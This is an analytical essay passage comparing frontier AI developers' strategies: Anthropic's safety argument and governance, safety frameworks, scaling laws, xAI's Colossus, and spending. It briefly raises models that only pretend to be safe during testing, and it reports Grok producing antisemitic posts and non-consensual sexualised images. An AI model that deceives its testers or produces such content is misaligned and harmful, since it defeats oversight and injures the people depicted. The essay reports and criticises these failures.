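Nobody has measured what the last row requires. In an invented example, the chance of a catastrophe from AI is 10% without Anthropic. Anthropic's research and example lower it by two percentage points, but the added competition makes all developers hurry, which raises it by 1.5 points, for a total of 9.5%. If the hurry adds three points instead, the total is 11%, and the world is worse off with Anthropic. A reader can therefore accept everything Anthropic claims about the value of frontier research and still reject its conclusion that its presence at the frontier makes the world safer.

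Anthropic's uncertainty about how hard AI safety will be makes it harder to weigh the benefits of its strategy against the risks. In 2023 it described three possibilities: existing safety methods may nearly suffice, safety may be achievable with great effort, or controlling a system more capable than people may be essentially impossible. Frontier research is most valuable in the second case. If existing methods nearly suffice, a catastrophe is unlikely whichever company leads. If control is impossible, Anthropic says its job would be to prove this and warn others. Until it did so, its commercial success would have brought the danger closer.

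The company admits that a hopeless situation might look like an easy one until very powerful systems exist, because a model that passes every test may be safe or may only be pretending to be. It promises to act as though it might be in the worst case until it has sufficient evidence that it is not. The essay names no particular finding that would make the company stop.

### The race to the top, tested on safety frameworks

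The "race to the top" is the hope that one developer's higher standards will push its competitors to adopt them. The best example is the spread of safety frameworks, which began within months of Anthropic publishing one.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI announced a team for severe risks and said it would write a policy |
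| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments and companies met at Bletchley Park in Britain |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | Meta published a framework and xAI a draft, around the time of the Paris summit |

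In Seoul, the companies promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. Within eight months of one mid-sized developer adopting this practice, most of the leading developers had publicly accepted it.

At least two other causes could have produced this sequence of dates. Anthropic credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with inspiring its policy. The British government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley meeting, and the practices it recommended included rules tied to capability. OpenAI's October announcement came a day before the government published the companies' answers. Meta and xAI published their policies more than sixteen months after Anthropic, in the same month as the Paris summit, which was the deadline set in Seoul. Their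 timing suggests that they were responding to the deadline rather than to a competitor.

The evidence that Anthropic influenced OpenAI is stronger. The two companies competed for the same researchers and customers, and OpenAI published a similarly designed framework ninety days after Anthropic did. This evidence is still circumstantial, because OpenAI may already have been working on one. Anthropic's most likely contribution was to show that a company selling AI could operate under such rules, which METR could not show by proposing them. It was also easier for the governments at Seoul to ask companies for such frameworks once three large developers already had them.

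Even on this favourable reading, the episode doesn't support trying to lead the market. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it published the policy, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article on the policy's history. It had a strong model but a small share of the market. So the best argument for the race to the top supports only being close enough to the frontier that competitors pay attention.

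Competitors can also copy one another in weakening safety commitments. Anthropic's first policy stated that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if a model's capabilities outpaced the safeguards. One longtime critic told the newsletter's author that employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them to a mast, like Ulysses sailing past the sirens. Anthropic loosened that promise in its 2026 rewrite, and a competitor that had followed its example in 2023 could now loosen its own.

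Influence on law is easier to trace, because legislators leave a record. In September 2025 California adopted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Anthropic had endorsed the bill a few weeks earlier. The law made a voluntary practice mandatory, and its supporters could point out that these companies were already doing most of what it required. A year before, though, Anthropic had asked California to narrow a stricter bill, SB 1047, and gave the amended version only cautious approval before the governor vetoed it. A developer with influence over the law will tend to use it to support rules it can easily meet.

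### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

The argument also assumes that the company will stay cautious once it is rich. Its status as a public benefit corporation helps a little. Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities to serve its purpose, even at their expense, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The legal form allows directors to do this but does little to compel them. Delaware law lets stockholders above a minimum holding sue over how directors balance their duties, but the wider public that the company exists to benefit has no such right.

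The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power. It holds one special share, called Class T, with which it elects and removes a majority of the board. Anthropic states in the prospectus that this share has no economic rights and no vote on other matters put to stockholders generally. The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which cites Anthropic's announcement.

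According to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), the first of Anthropic's seven draft prospectuses gave the founders no special share and left control with the trust. A later draft added Class F, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. A company owned by the seven founders holds the share, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it.

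According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the public's if most of the founders can't agree. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Directing it takes four votes while all seven founders remain, but if only three remained, two people could direct a majority of the general vote.

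If public investors wanted Anthropic to release models faster, they would lose the vote unless the founders were deadlocked. Even if they bought every ordinary share, they would have 49.9% of the general vote, and they have no say over the trust's directors. The structure therefore protects a costly safety decision very well against shareholders who dislike it.

If the executives wanted to release a model that the trustees considered dangerous, the trustees couldn't forbid the launch. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* (TheWrap, 2023) cites a spokesperson as saying that they can't dismiss the chief executive either. They could appeal to the directors they elected, replace any who refused to act, and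 wait for the new majority to delay the model or change the management. That might take weeks, and the model could be on sale by then.

The founders can't use their Class F shares to vote the trust's directors out, and employees can vote their Class E shares only on limited matters. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. So the trust can restrain executives who have lost their colleagues' confidence, but probably not a united company that believes the trustees are wrong.

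A vacancy has also left the trust without a majority on the board. In early October 2026, loops counted seven board seats, four of which belonged to the trust, but one of those four had been empty since May. That left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. In the same post, loops complained that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, which probably contains the rules for dissolving the trust.

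After the founders leave, the trust becomes the strongest body in the company. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* says the board will then divide into three groups whose terms end in different years, which slows a hostile takeover. Much will depend on who the trustees are. Lichtenberg lists a global-health executive, the head of a national-security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a Harvard physicist and one vacant seat. In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center. Mowshowitz describes the present trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members may well recognise a conflict of interest or a reckless executive, but they would need technical advice to judge whether a model's good test results were genuine.

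OpenAI's experience shows how little formal powers can matter in a crisis. Its board had the legal right to dismiss Altman and used it on 17 November 2023. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he was back four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. Many of the employees who revolted held valuable equity. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and clients at the time that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap she thought it could happen there.

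Hadfield's view seems safer. Anthropic's staff could also threaten to leave, and its customers and cloud suppliers have influence under any share structure. The trust has not yet publicly overruled the founders over a model, so nobody knows whether it would prevail.

### A company with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He later said he regretted it, and he left OpenAI in May 2024. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. The company planned to build one product, a safe system far more capable than people, and to sell nothing until it was finished. Its founders argued that this would protect both safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure.

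The plan rests on the view that a cautious developer should build the most powerful systems and can do so without customers. This was partly right about funding. Investors reportedly put in $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion in the spring of 2025, when they valued the company at $32 billion even though it had no product. That is a lot of money for research but very little for competing at the frontier, where Anthropic has raised $141 billion by Mowshowitz's count.

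Refusing to sell didn't protect the company from its competitors either. Meta tried to buy it in 2025, and when Sutskever declined, Meta hired the company's chief executive, Gross, and Sutskever took over the post.

The plan has drawbacks. A company without users gives competitors no practices to copy, and outsiders can't test models they never see. The company also plans to introduce its strongest system to a world that has no experience with weaker ones, a problem OpenAI devised iterative deployment to avoid. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that going straight to superintelligence was still the default, but that he now saw more value in letting people encounter powerful AI gradually, because they find it hard to imagine a system they have not seen. The company had still released no product by the end of that year. Although it has raised money on caution alone,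 it has not shown that a developer can reach the frontier that way.

### Critics of the argument, and Anthropic's replies

The most common objection is that another strong competitor speeds up the race. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 essay, Andy Matuschak complains that the essay doesn't discuss incentives, although the founders, investors and employees would all gain enormously from moving faster. He adds that it doesn't explain how the company's actions would affect other developers or why they would pay attention to its safety research. The complaint about influence on other developers looks weaker since safety frameworks spread among them, but the complaint about incentives has become stronger as the company has grown.

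Some critics go further and accuse Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier forward. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and presented it as an advance on the best existing models. In its published essay, Anthropic had made a weaker commitment. It said it generally wouldn't publish research that advanced capabilities and would be thoughtful about demonstrating new ones, and it described how it had held back the first Claude. Readers could easily take this for a policy of staying behind the frontier, and the company gained goodwill from those who did.

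The prospectus makes the objection harder to answer. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's business plan as centered on using AI to build better AI ("closing the loop"), and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. In 2023, Anthropic listed the same feedback loop among the reasons powerful AI might arrive dangerously fast.

Anthropic replies that stepping back would remove a cautious developer and its influence without stopping the others. It supports slowing down if the whole industry does. This position is consistent, but it depends entirely on the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless, and each new strong competitor makes that more likely. A developer that says it can't stop because others won't also gives its competitors that reason to continue.

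The other main criticism is that safety works as marketing. Anthropic does benefit from its reputation. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, companies with products built on GPT-4 looked for an alternative, and TheWrap describes Anthropic as waiting for them. Kouteiheika mocks the company for talking about safety while working with the American military, and thinks the real danger is that a few rich and powerful people will monopolise the technology.

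Profiting from safety does not prove that Anthropic is acting in bad faith. The company can argue that a race to the top works only if safety attracts customers, since competitors will copy what wins business. It can also point to its dispute with the Pentagon, in which it kept limits on military use despite the commercial risk.

Customers, however, have to rely on a developer's reputation for safety because they can't inspect the safety itself. A bank choosing between two models can compare their prices and try them on its own work, but it can't tell which is more likely to deceive its developer in an unusual situation. If competitors can win the same customers by publishing similar documents, they have little commercial reason to do the expensive research. Anthropic's most useful response is its promise to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access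 to its models and processes. According to Mowshowitz, it will do this without waiting for the rest of the industry. These assessors could check some of what customers can't, provided they are free to publish what they find.

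## The case for putting computing power first

Supporters of a compute-led strategy think data centres largely determine the outcome, because more compute produces more capable models and a developer whose models fall behind will have no influence over how AI develops. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, treat their data centres as a means to other goals.

### What Musk, Zuckerberg and Google's leaders argue

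Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI training in March 2023, and announced xAI four months later. At an event for start-up founders in June 2025, he explained that he had changed his mind because AI was coming with or without him, so he could only choose between watching and taking part. Anthropic starts from the same premise, but Musk concluded that a latecomer had to build faster than everyone else. In September 2026 he promised to keep accelerating, according to TecnoAndroid's *Colossus 2, Musk punta su 660.000 GPU Blackwell entro il 2026*. He expected his company to have models comparable to the best from Anthropic and OpenAI within two or three months, and to take the lead in about six if its growth kept speeding up.

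Musk has also argued since 2023 that an AI built to seek the truth and understand the universe would want to preserve humanity, because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them. This is a weak guarantee of safety, because a zoologist can find an animal fascinating and still keep it in a cage, and nobody has shown how to reliably train a model to have this kind of curiosity.

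Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July 2025 that Meta would put hundreds of billions of dollars into compute to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that its existing business could pay for this. Two months later he conceded that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but he thought building too slowly was riskier, since a company that had planned for superintelligence to arrive in five years would be badly placed in the market if it arrived in three. He also makes an argument about the wider world, that superintelligence should serve individuals' own goals rather than sit in one central system, and Meta can press for this only if it has superintelligence to offer.

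Google's leaders reason about investment in much the same way. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, told investors in 2024 that the risk of investing too little was far greater than the risk of investing too much. But Google can also claim that its own chips and advertising profits make it more patient. When OpenAI announced adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he was surprised it had moved so early and that he felt no pressure to rush a decision about adverts in Google's own chatbot.

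Google's history only partly supports this. Before ChatGPT, Google had a capable chatbot but did not release it to the public. Jeff Dean, a senior researcher there, told staff that a company with Google's reputation had to move more cautiously than a start-up. Less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google announced a rival, Bard, whose promotional material contained a mistake about a space telescope. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google's profits had not protected it from the pressure to release, because they came from the search business that chatbots threatened.

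The more convincing argument for putting computing power first is that rules for frontier AI will achieve little unless the companies with the most compute follow them. The stronger claim, that a developer without compute has no influence, goes too far. METR has never trained a frontier model, yet all five developers adopted the kind of safety framework it proposed. A company with the most compute could also use its influence to weaken the rules.

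### How loss falls as compute grows

The claim that capability follows compute has a mathematical basis. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models to find out how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. They measured each model's loss, which falls as the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. They fitted this formula to the results:

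L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

| Symbol | Meaning | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Loss at the end of pre-training | |
| N | Number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts | |
| D | Number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text | |
| E | Loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable | 1.69 |
| A and α | Size of the loss caused by a limited model, and how fast it shrinks as the model grows | 406.4 and 0.34 |
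| B and β | Size of the loss caused by limited text, and how fast it shrinks as the text grows | 410.7 and 0.28 |

Training takes about C = 6ND calculations, so with a fixed C, a developer that doubles the model must halve the text. Making the model 1% larger lowers A/N^α by about α per cent, while using 1% less text raises B/D^β by about β per cent. At the best split these two changes cancel out:

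α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two terms therefore stay in a fixed ratio as compute grows, which means that they shrink at the same rate. Combining this condition with C = 6ND gives the best model size and amount of text for any budget (∝ means "grows in proportion to"):

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Putting either result back into its term of the loss formula gives the rate at which the loss falls:

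L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

L − E is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. With the published values, the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30%, because 10^(−0.154) is about 0.70. A hundred times the compute roughly halves it.

Work from 2020 had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make its model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the earlier error to measurements taken early in training runs, which favoured large models trained too briefly. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher, a model four times its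 size trained with about as much compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula also needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published graph and found that the formula fit them poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded an exponent too much, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected exponents are about 0.348 and 0.366, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 34%. The corrected formula also implies about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which matches the ratio used for Chinchilla, whereas the original implied about 70.

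For a model like Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives a loss of about 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the loss to 1.92. The geometric mean probability that such a model assigns to the correct next token would rise from 13.9% to 14.6%, and a perfect model would reach only 16.2%. Small improvements in prediction have nevertheless come with large improvements in what models can do. The formula doesn't predict which abilities will appear, or whether a model will use them safely.

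This regularity lets a compute-led company estimate the result of a training run before paying for the data centre. But the returns diminish: by the corrected formula, a company with twice its competitor's compute has a reducible loss only 12% lower. Chinchilla's better split of compute between model size and training text was worth roughly as much as doubling Gopher's compute, so a competitor with better methods can cancel out that advantage without building more data centres.

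### Why reinforcement learning and longer reasoning changed the picture

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a company with millions of users also has to pay to run the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that developers now train smaller models on far more text than the rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

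A larger change came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI showed that o1's results in mathematics and programming improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason about each question. The Chinchilla formula, which covers neither, applies to training on text that a developer has collected. In reinforcement learning, a model produces new training material by attempting tasks, so a developer can use compute to generate data when a program can check the answers. xAI pursued this idea with Grok 4 in July 2025, saying it had used its 200,000-chip cluster to run reinforcement learning on the scale of pre-training.

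This gave developers more ways to use chips, but it didn't guarantee that the company with the most chips would win. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with limited access to the best American chips, published a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as o1.

Longer reasoning also makes safety testing harder. Suppose a model solves a dangerous task in 10% of its attempts, and its user can tell when an attempt has worked. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 88%. A tester who allows only one attempt would badly underestimate what a user with plenty of compute could do. A model below a capability threshold at release might therefore cross it later without further training.

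### Colossus as a test of the strategy

xAI began building Colossus in a disused factory in Memphis in 2024. SpaceX told investors that the first Colossus had come online in 122 days and the second in 91, and that together they provided about one gigawatt, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). The record times cover only the first stages of the sites. Estimates by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, reported by Barrientos, in *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Will Build More AI Computing Power*, put the capacity built in those periods at about 150 and 210 megawatts. That is still very fast. SemiAnalysis credits standardised equipment and access to Tesla's factories.

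xAI also built faster than the local grid could supply it. Barrientos reports that Colossus 2 has 89 gas turbines able to produce about 2.5 gigawatts, though emissions limits allow only about half of that over the long term. In 2025 civil-rights and environmental groups accused xAI of running turbines in Memphis without the necessary permits. The county later approved 15 of them. By early November 2026 Colossus 2 had the computing power of about 1.11 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and was the largest AI data centre in the world, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI in *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026).

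xAI's capabilities haven't grown as quickly as its computing power. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, drawing on reporting by The New York Times, says xAI used less than half of the capacity at Colossus during 2025. In August 2026, Musk temporarily renamed a staff chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". In November, the head of the company's AI division told staff they were falling behind Anthropic, which rents some of the Colossus chips.

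xAI can fairly reply that it is younger than its competitors and installed many of its chips only recently. SpaceX has told investors to expect a "step change" from a coming model with several trillion parameters. Until that model arrives, the evidence suggests that compute is necessary at the frontier but not enough to lead. Meta learned something similar in April 2025, when its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers despite its huge data centres. Zuckerberg responded by offering researchers extraordinary sums to join him.

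### How more compute could raise or lower risk

Data centres are expensive whether or not a company uses them well, and their chips lose value as better ones appear. A company that has borrowed or raised money for them needs results on schedule. If it rents out chips, it can also see how much income a delay would lose. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic will eventually pay xAI about $3.1 billion a month. If xAI kept a tenth of that capacity for six weeks to repair a dangerous model, it would lose roughly $430 million in rent.

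Musk has reportedly told staff that revenue per chip matters more than benchmark performance, and that he could fire people immediately for wasting chips. A safety experiment brings in no revenue and can look like waste when it finds nothing wrong. A researcher who knows this may ask for fewer chips or run shorter tests.

A company's safety team can also grow more slowly than its computing power. The company can order another 100,000 chips and have them running within months, but experienced safety researchers are scarce, and they need time to learn how a particular model fails. If the number of training runs grows fivefold and the safety team stays the same size, the team has a fifth as much time for each run.

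Plentiful compute makes some safety work much easier. A company can test a model on millions of invented conversations, give it many attempts at each dangerous task, and use a second model to monitor everything the first one does. If the monitor is a tenth of the size of the main model and processes every token, monitoring adds roughly a tenth to the computation required.

The scaling formula suggests that a developer could move 10% of its training compute to safety work and lose little capability, because its reducible loss would rise by only about 2%. Reinforcement learning may follow a different curve, and executives in a close race may resent even a small drop in capability. Still, this is the best safety argument for building a large reserve of compute, and it also means that a company with such a reserve has little excuse for neglecting safety.

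Renting out chips could also help by making xAI less dependent on releasing Grok quickly, if it earns enough from Anthropic and Google. Google claims that it doesn't depend on quick releases either. But xAI's handling of Grok so far shows little sign of patience.

### Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk had complained in June about the sources behind Grok's answers, and on 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. xAI had also instructed Grok in its system prompt not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported.

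xAI deleted posts, removed the line and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. It launched Grok 4 the next day. On 12 July it apologised and blamed a change to code outside the language model, which had brought back old instructions for 16 hours. These told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. As a result, xAI said, Grok had echoed extremist posts by users. The company removed the code and published the new system prompt.

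The explanation is plausible and resembles OpenAI's account of the flattering ChatGPT update, since both companies had pushed a model too far towards pleasing its users. But xAI had already had a warning in May 2025, when an unauthorised change to the prompt made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI then promised to review changes to the prompt and monitor Grok's answers around the clock, yet less than two months later the July change went live and stayed in place for 16 hours. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content, and a Polish minister said he would report xAI to the European Commission.

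### Sexualised images of real people

The more serious failure began just before Christmas 2025, when Grok gained an "edit image" button that let people alter any picture on X, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*. Some people used it to undress women and children in photographs without their consent. Grok replied publicly, so the victims and everyone else could see the altered pictures.

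AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% of the images contained people in minimal clothing. Of these, 81% showed people who appeared to be women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. A Google model judged the ages, so the last figure is rough. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, says that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Her source, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, worked from a sample, so 23,000 is an estimate rather than a minimum. It also counted sexualised images of children, some of which may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

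X first warned users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January it limited image-making in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers, and British ministers condemned the move for turning an abuse into a premium service. By 15 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people, and Ofcom (2026), Britain's media regulator, welcomed the change. Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when reporters told it the subject had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

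Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a time in January. Elsewhere, regulators have moved slowly:

| Authority | Action |
|---|---|
| Ofcom | Opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content, and it had still made no finding. |
| European Commission | Ordered X in January to keep its documents about Grok through 2026, then opened an investigation, which was unresolved in early December. |
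| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation in January and ordered xAI to stop the creation and distribution of such images. |
| European Union | Banned AI systems for undressing people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. |

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that X could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and that in the most serious cases a court could block the site in Britain. X has already fixed a separate fault that showed pornography to some accounts without an age check. Ofcom has pointed out that British law doesn't cover every AI chatbot, which is one reason its case concerns the social network and not xAI. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports the Commission's order.

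Before it sold shares to the public, SpaceX warned investors that these inquiries could cause it to lose access to some markets, as had already happened, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that by December 2025 the company had set aside $530 million for possible legal losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's images.

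Musk defended Grok in January by saying that he knew of no naked images of minors it had made, that it was designed to refuse illegal requests, and that the company fixed the fault at once when someone tricked it. He also accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship. Punishing people who deliberately make abusive images is reasonable, and so is worrying about governments controlling what AI may say, but neither point explains why X offered the editing tool under other people's photographs with such weak restrictions. A short request often worked, so users didn't need much trickery. X also announced a block within about three weeks of adding the button, so it could probably have tried one before the launch.

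### Compute, leadership or product choices

The amount of compute can't explain these failures on its own. xAI could have put an editing button under strangers' photographs with half as many chips, and having twice as many would not have prevented it from testing the button first. The July posts came from a few lines of instructions. Both failures followed decisions about what Grok should be like and where people could use it.

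Some of those decisions were deliberate. SpaceX's share filing describes the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as designed to produce less reserved output, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She also found no mention of Grok in X's three annual risk reports to the EU, one of which rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk.

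Comparison with Google and Meta helps separate the causes. Google has at least comparable compute and released a very popular image editor in August 2025. Its safeguards were imperfect, and WIRED reported in December that users were coaxing Google's and OpenAI's chatbots into putting women in bikinis. But Google hadn't connected its editor to a social network where it would publish the results under the victim's own post, as X had. That choice probably explains much of the difference in the scale of misuse.

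Meta made a similar mistake despite having far more staff and formal review. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Its legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, so the problem was what the company was willing to permit, and more reviewers wouldn't necessarily have changed that.

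Leadership matters more at xAI because Musk intervenes in both the data centres and the chatbot's personality. He set the priorities that left Grok with a safety team of two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle takes this figure from press reports based on internal documents. Cost is a poor excuse for such a small team. If a chip costs $30,000 and a researcher costs $1 million a year, employing 50 safety researchers for a year would cost as much as about 1,700 chips, less than 1% of the 230,000 in the first Colossus.

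A compute-led strategy may still have contributed indirectly, by taking up the leaders' attention and adding pressure to attract enough users to justify the spending. SpaceX counted 117 million monthly users of Grok's features in March 2026, about a fifth of the combined audience of Grok and X, which gave xAI a reason to make the chatbot more provocative and easier to reach. In November 2026 the company laid off about 60 people who had worked on Grok's image and video tool, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. The tool is still available, but far fewer of the people who built it remain to maintain its safeguards.

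## Where the money, computing power and staff go

If the labels fit, OpenAI should spend unusually heavily on customers, Anthropic on safety and xAI on data centres. Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic and SpaceX published detailed accounts in 2026 because they were selling shares to the public. OpenAI said on 8 June that it had confidentially submitted a prospectus, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. But it plans to wait until 2027 to list, so its accounts remain private. Google and Meta publish accounts that don't separate the cost of frontier models from their other costs.

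### The five companies compared

No company publishes the size of its safety staff, so *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) relies on an estimate by Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of Olson's column, gives the figures for OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's financial figures below come from its amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026). xAI's financial figures come from SpaceX's third-quarter results, as reported in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026).

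| Developer | Revenue and main source | Compute spending or commitments | Safety staff, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Over $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, mostly from ChatGPT subscriptions (its finance chief, January 2026) | About $600 billion by 2030 (its plan as told to investors, CNBC, February 2026) | About 200 (Mentat) |
| Anthropic | $33.2 billion in January–September 2026, from Claude and applications built on it (The Tech Portal) | $895.4 billion committed by 30 September 2026 (The Tech Portal) | 119 (Glass.ai) |
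| xAI within SpaceX | $7.6 billion in July–September 2026, mostly from renting out compute (Sriram) | $16.4 billion of capital spending in July–September 2026 (Sriram) | Two or three (Mentat) |
| Google | About $403 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising (its parent company's annual results) | About $91 billion of capital spending in 2025 (the same results) | Roughly 50 at Google DeepMind (what remains of Glass.ai's total) |
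| Meta | About $201 billion in 2025, almost all from advertising (its annual results) | About $72 billion of capital spending in 2025 (the same results) | No figure published |

The compute column mixes capital spending, which is what a company spent on buildings and equipment in one period, with commitments, which are promises to pay over many years. The figures for Google and Meta also cover the whole company, including the data centres that run search and Instagram. OpenAI's revenue figure is nearly a year old, and its revenue is probably much higher now.

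The revenue column is more useful because it shows which companies depend on selling AI. Google and Meta can fall back on advertising, and SpaceX on satellite internet. Anthropic gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI tools, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. So Anthropic, the safety-led company, is among those that most need to keep selling AI, and OpenAI is in much the same position.

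### Research and customers

Anthropic's prospectus is the best evidence of how a frontier developer divides its compute. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It spent at most 27% of this on serving paying customers and up to $640 million (about 7%) on free access. At least $5.93 billion, about two thirds, paid for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

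That sounds like an organisation that mainly does research and also sells products, but OpenAI looked similar when the two were last comparable. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training. The years differ and the OpenAI figure is an outside estimate, so a gap of a few percentage points would not be meaningful. Still, the product-led company doesn't seem to have sacrificed research to serve customers.

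The developers could still differ in how they divide their research budgets, since "research" covers both making a model more capable and finding out whether it deceives people. None of the five discloses the share that goes to safety. Anthropic could have spent 1% of its $5.93 billion six-month research budget on safety experiments, or $59 million, or it could have spent 20%, or $1.2 billion. Both figures are consistent with everything the company has published.

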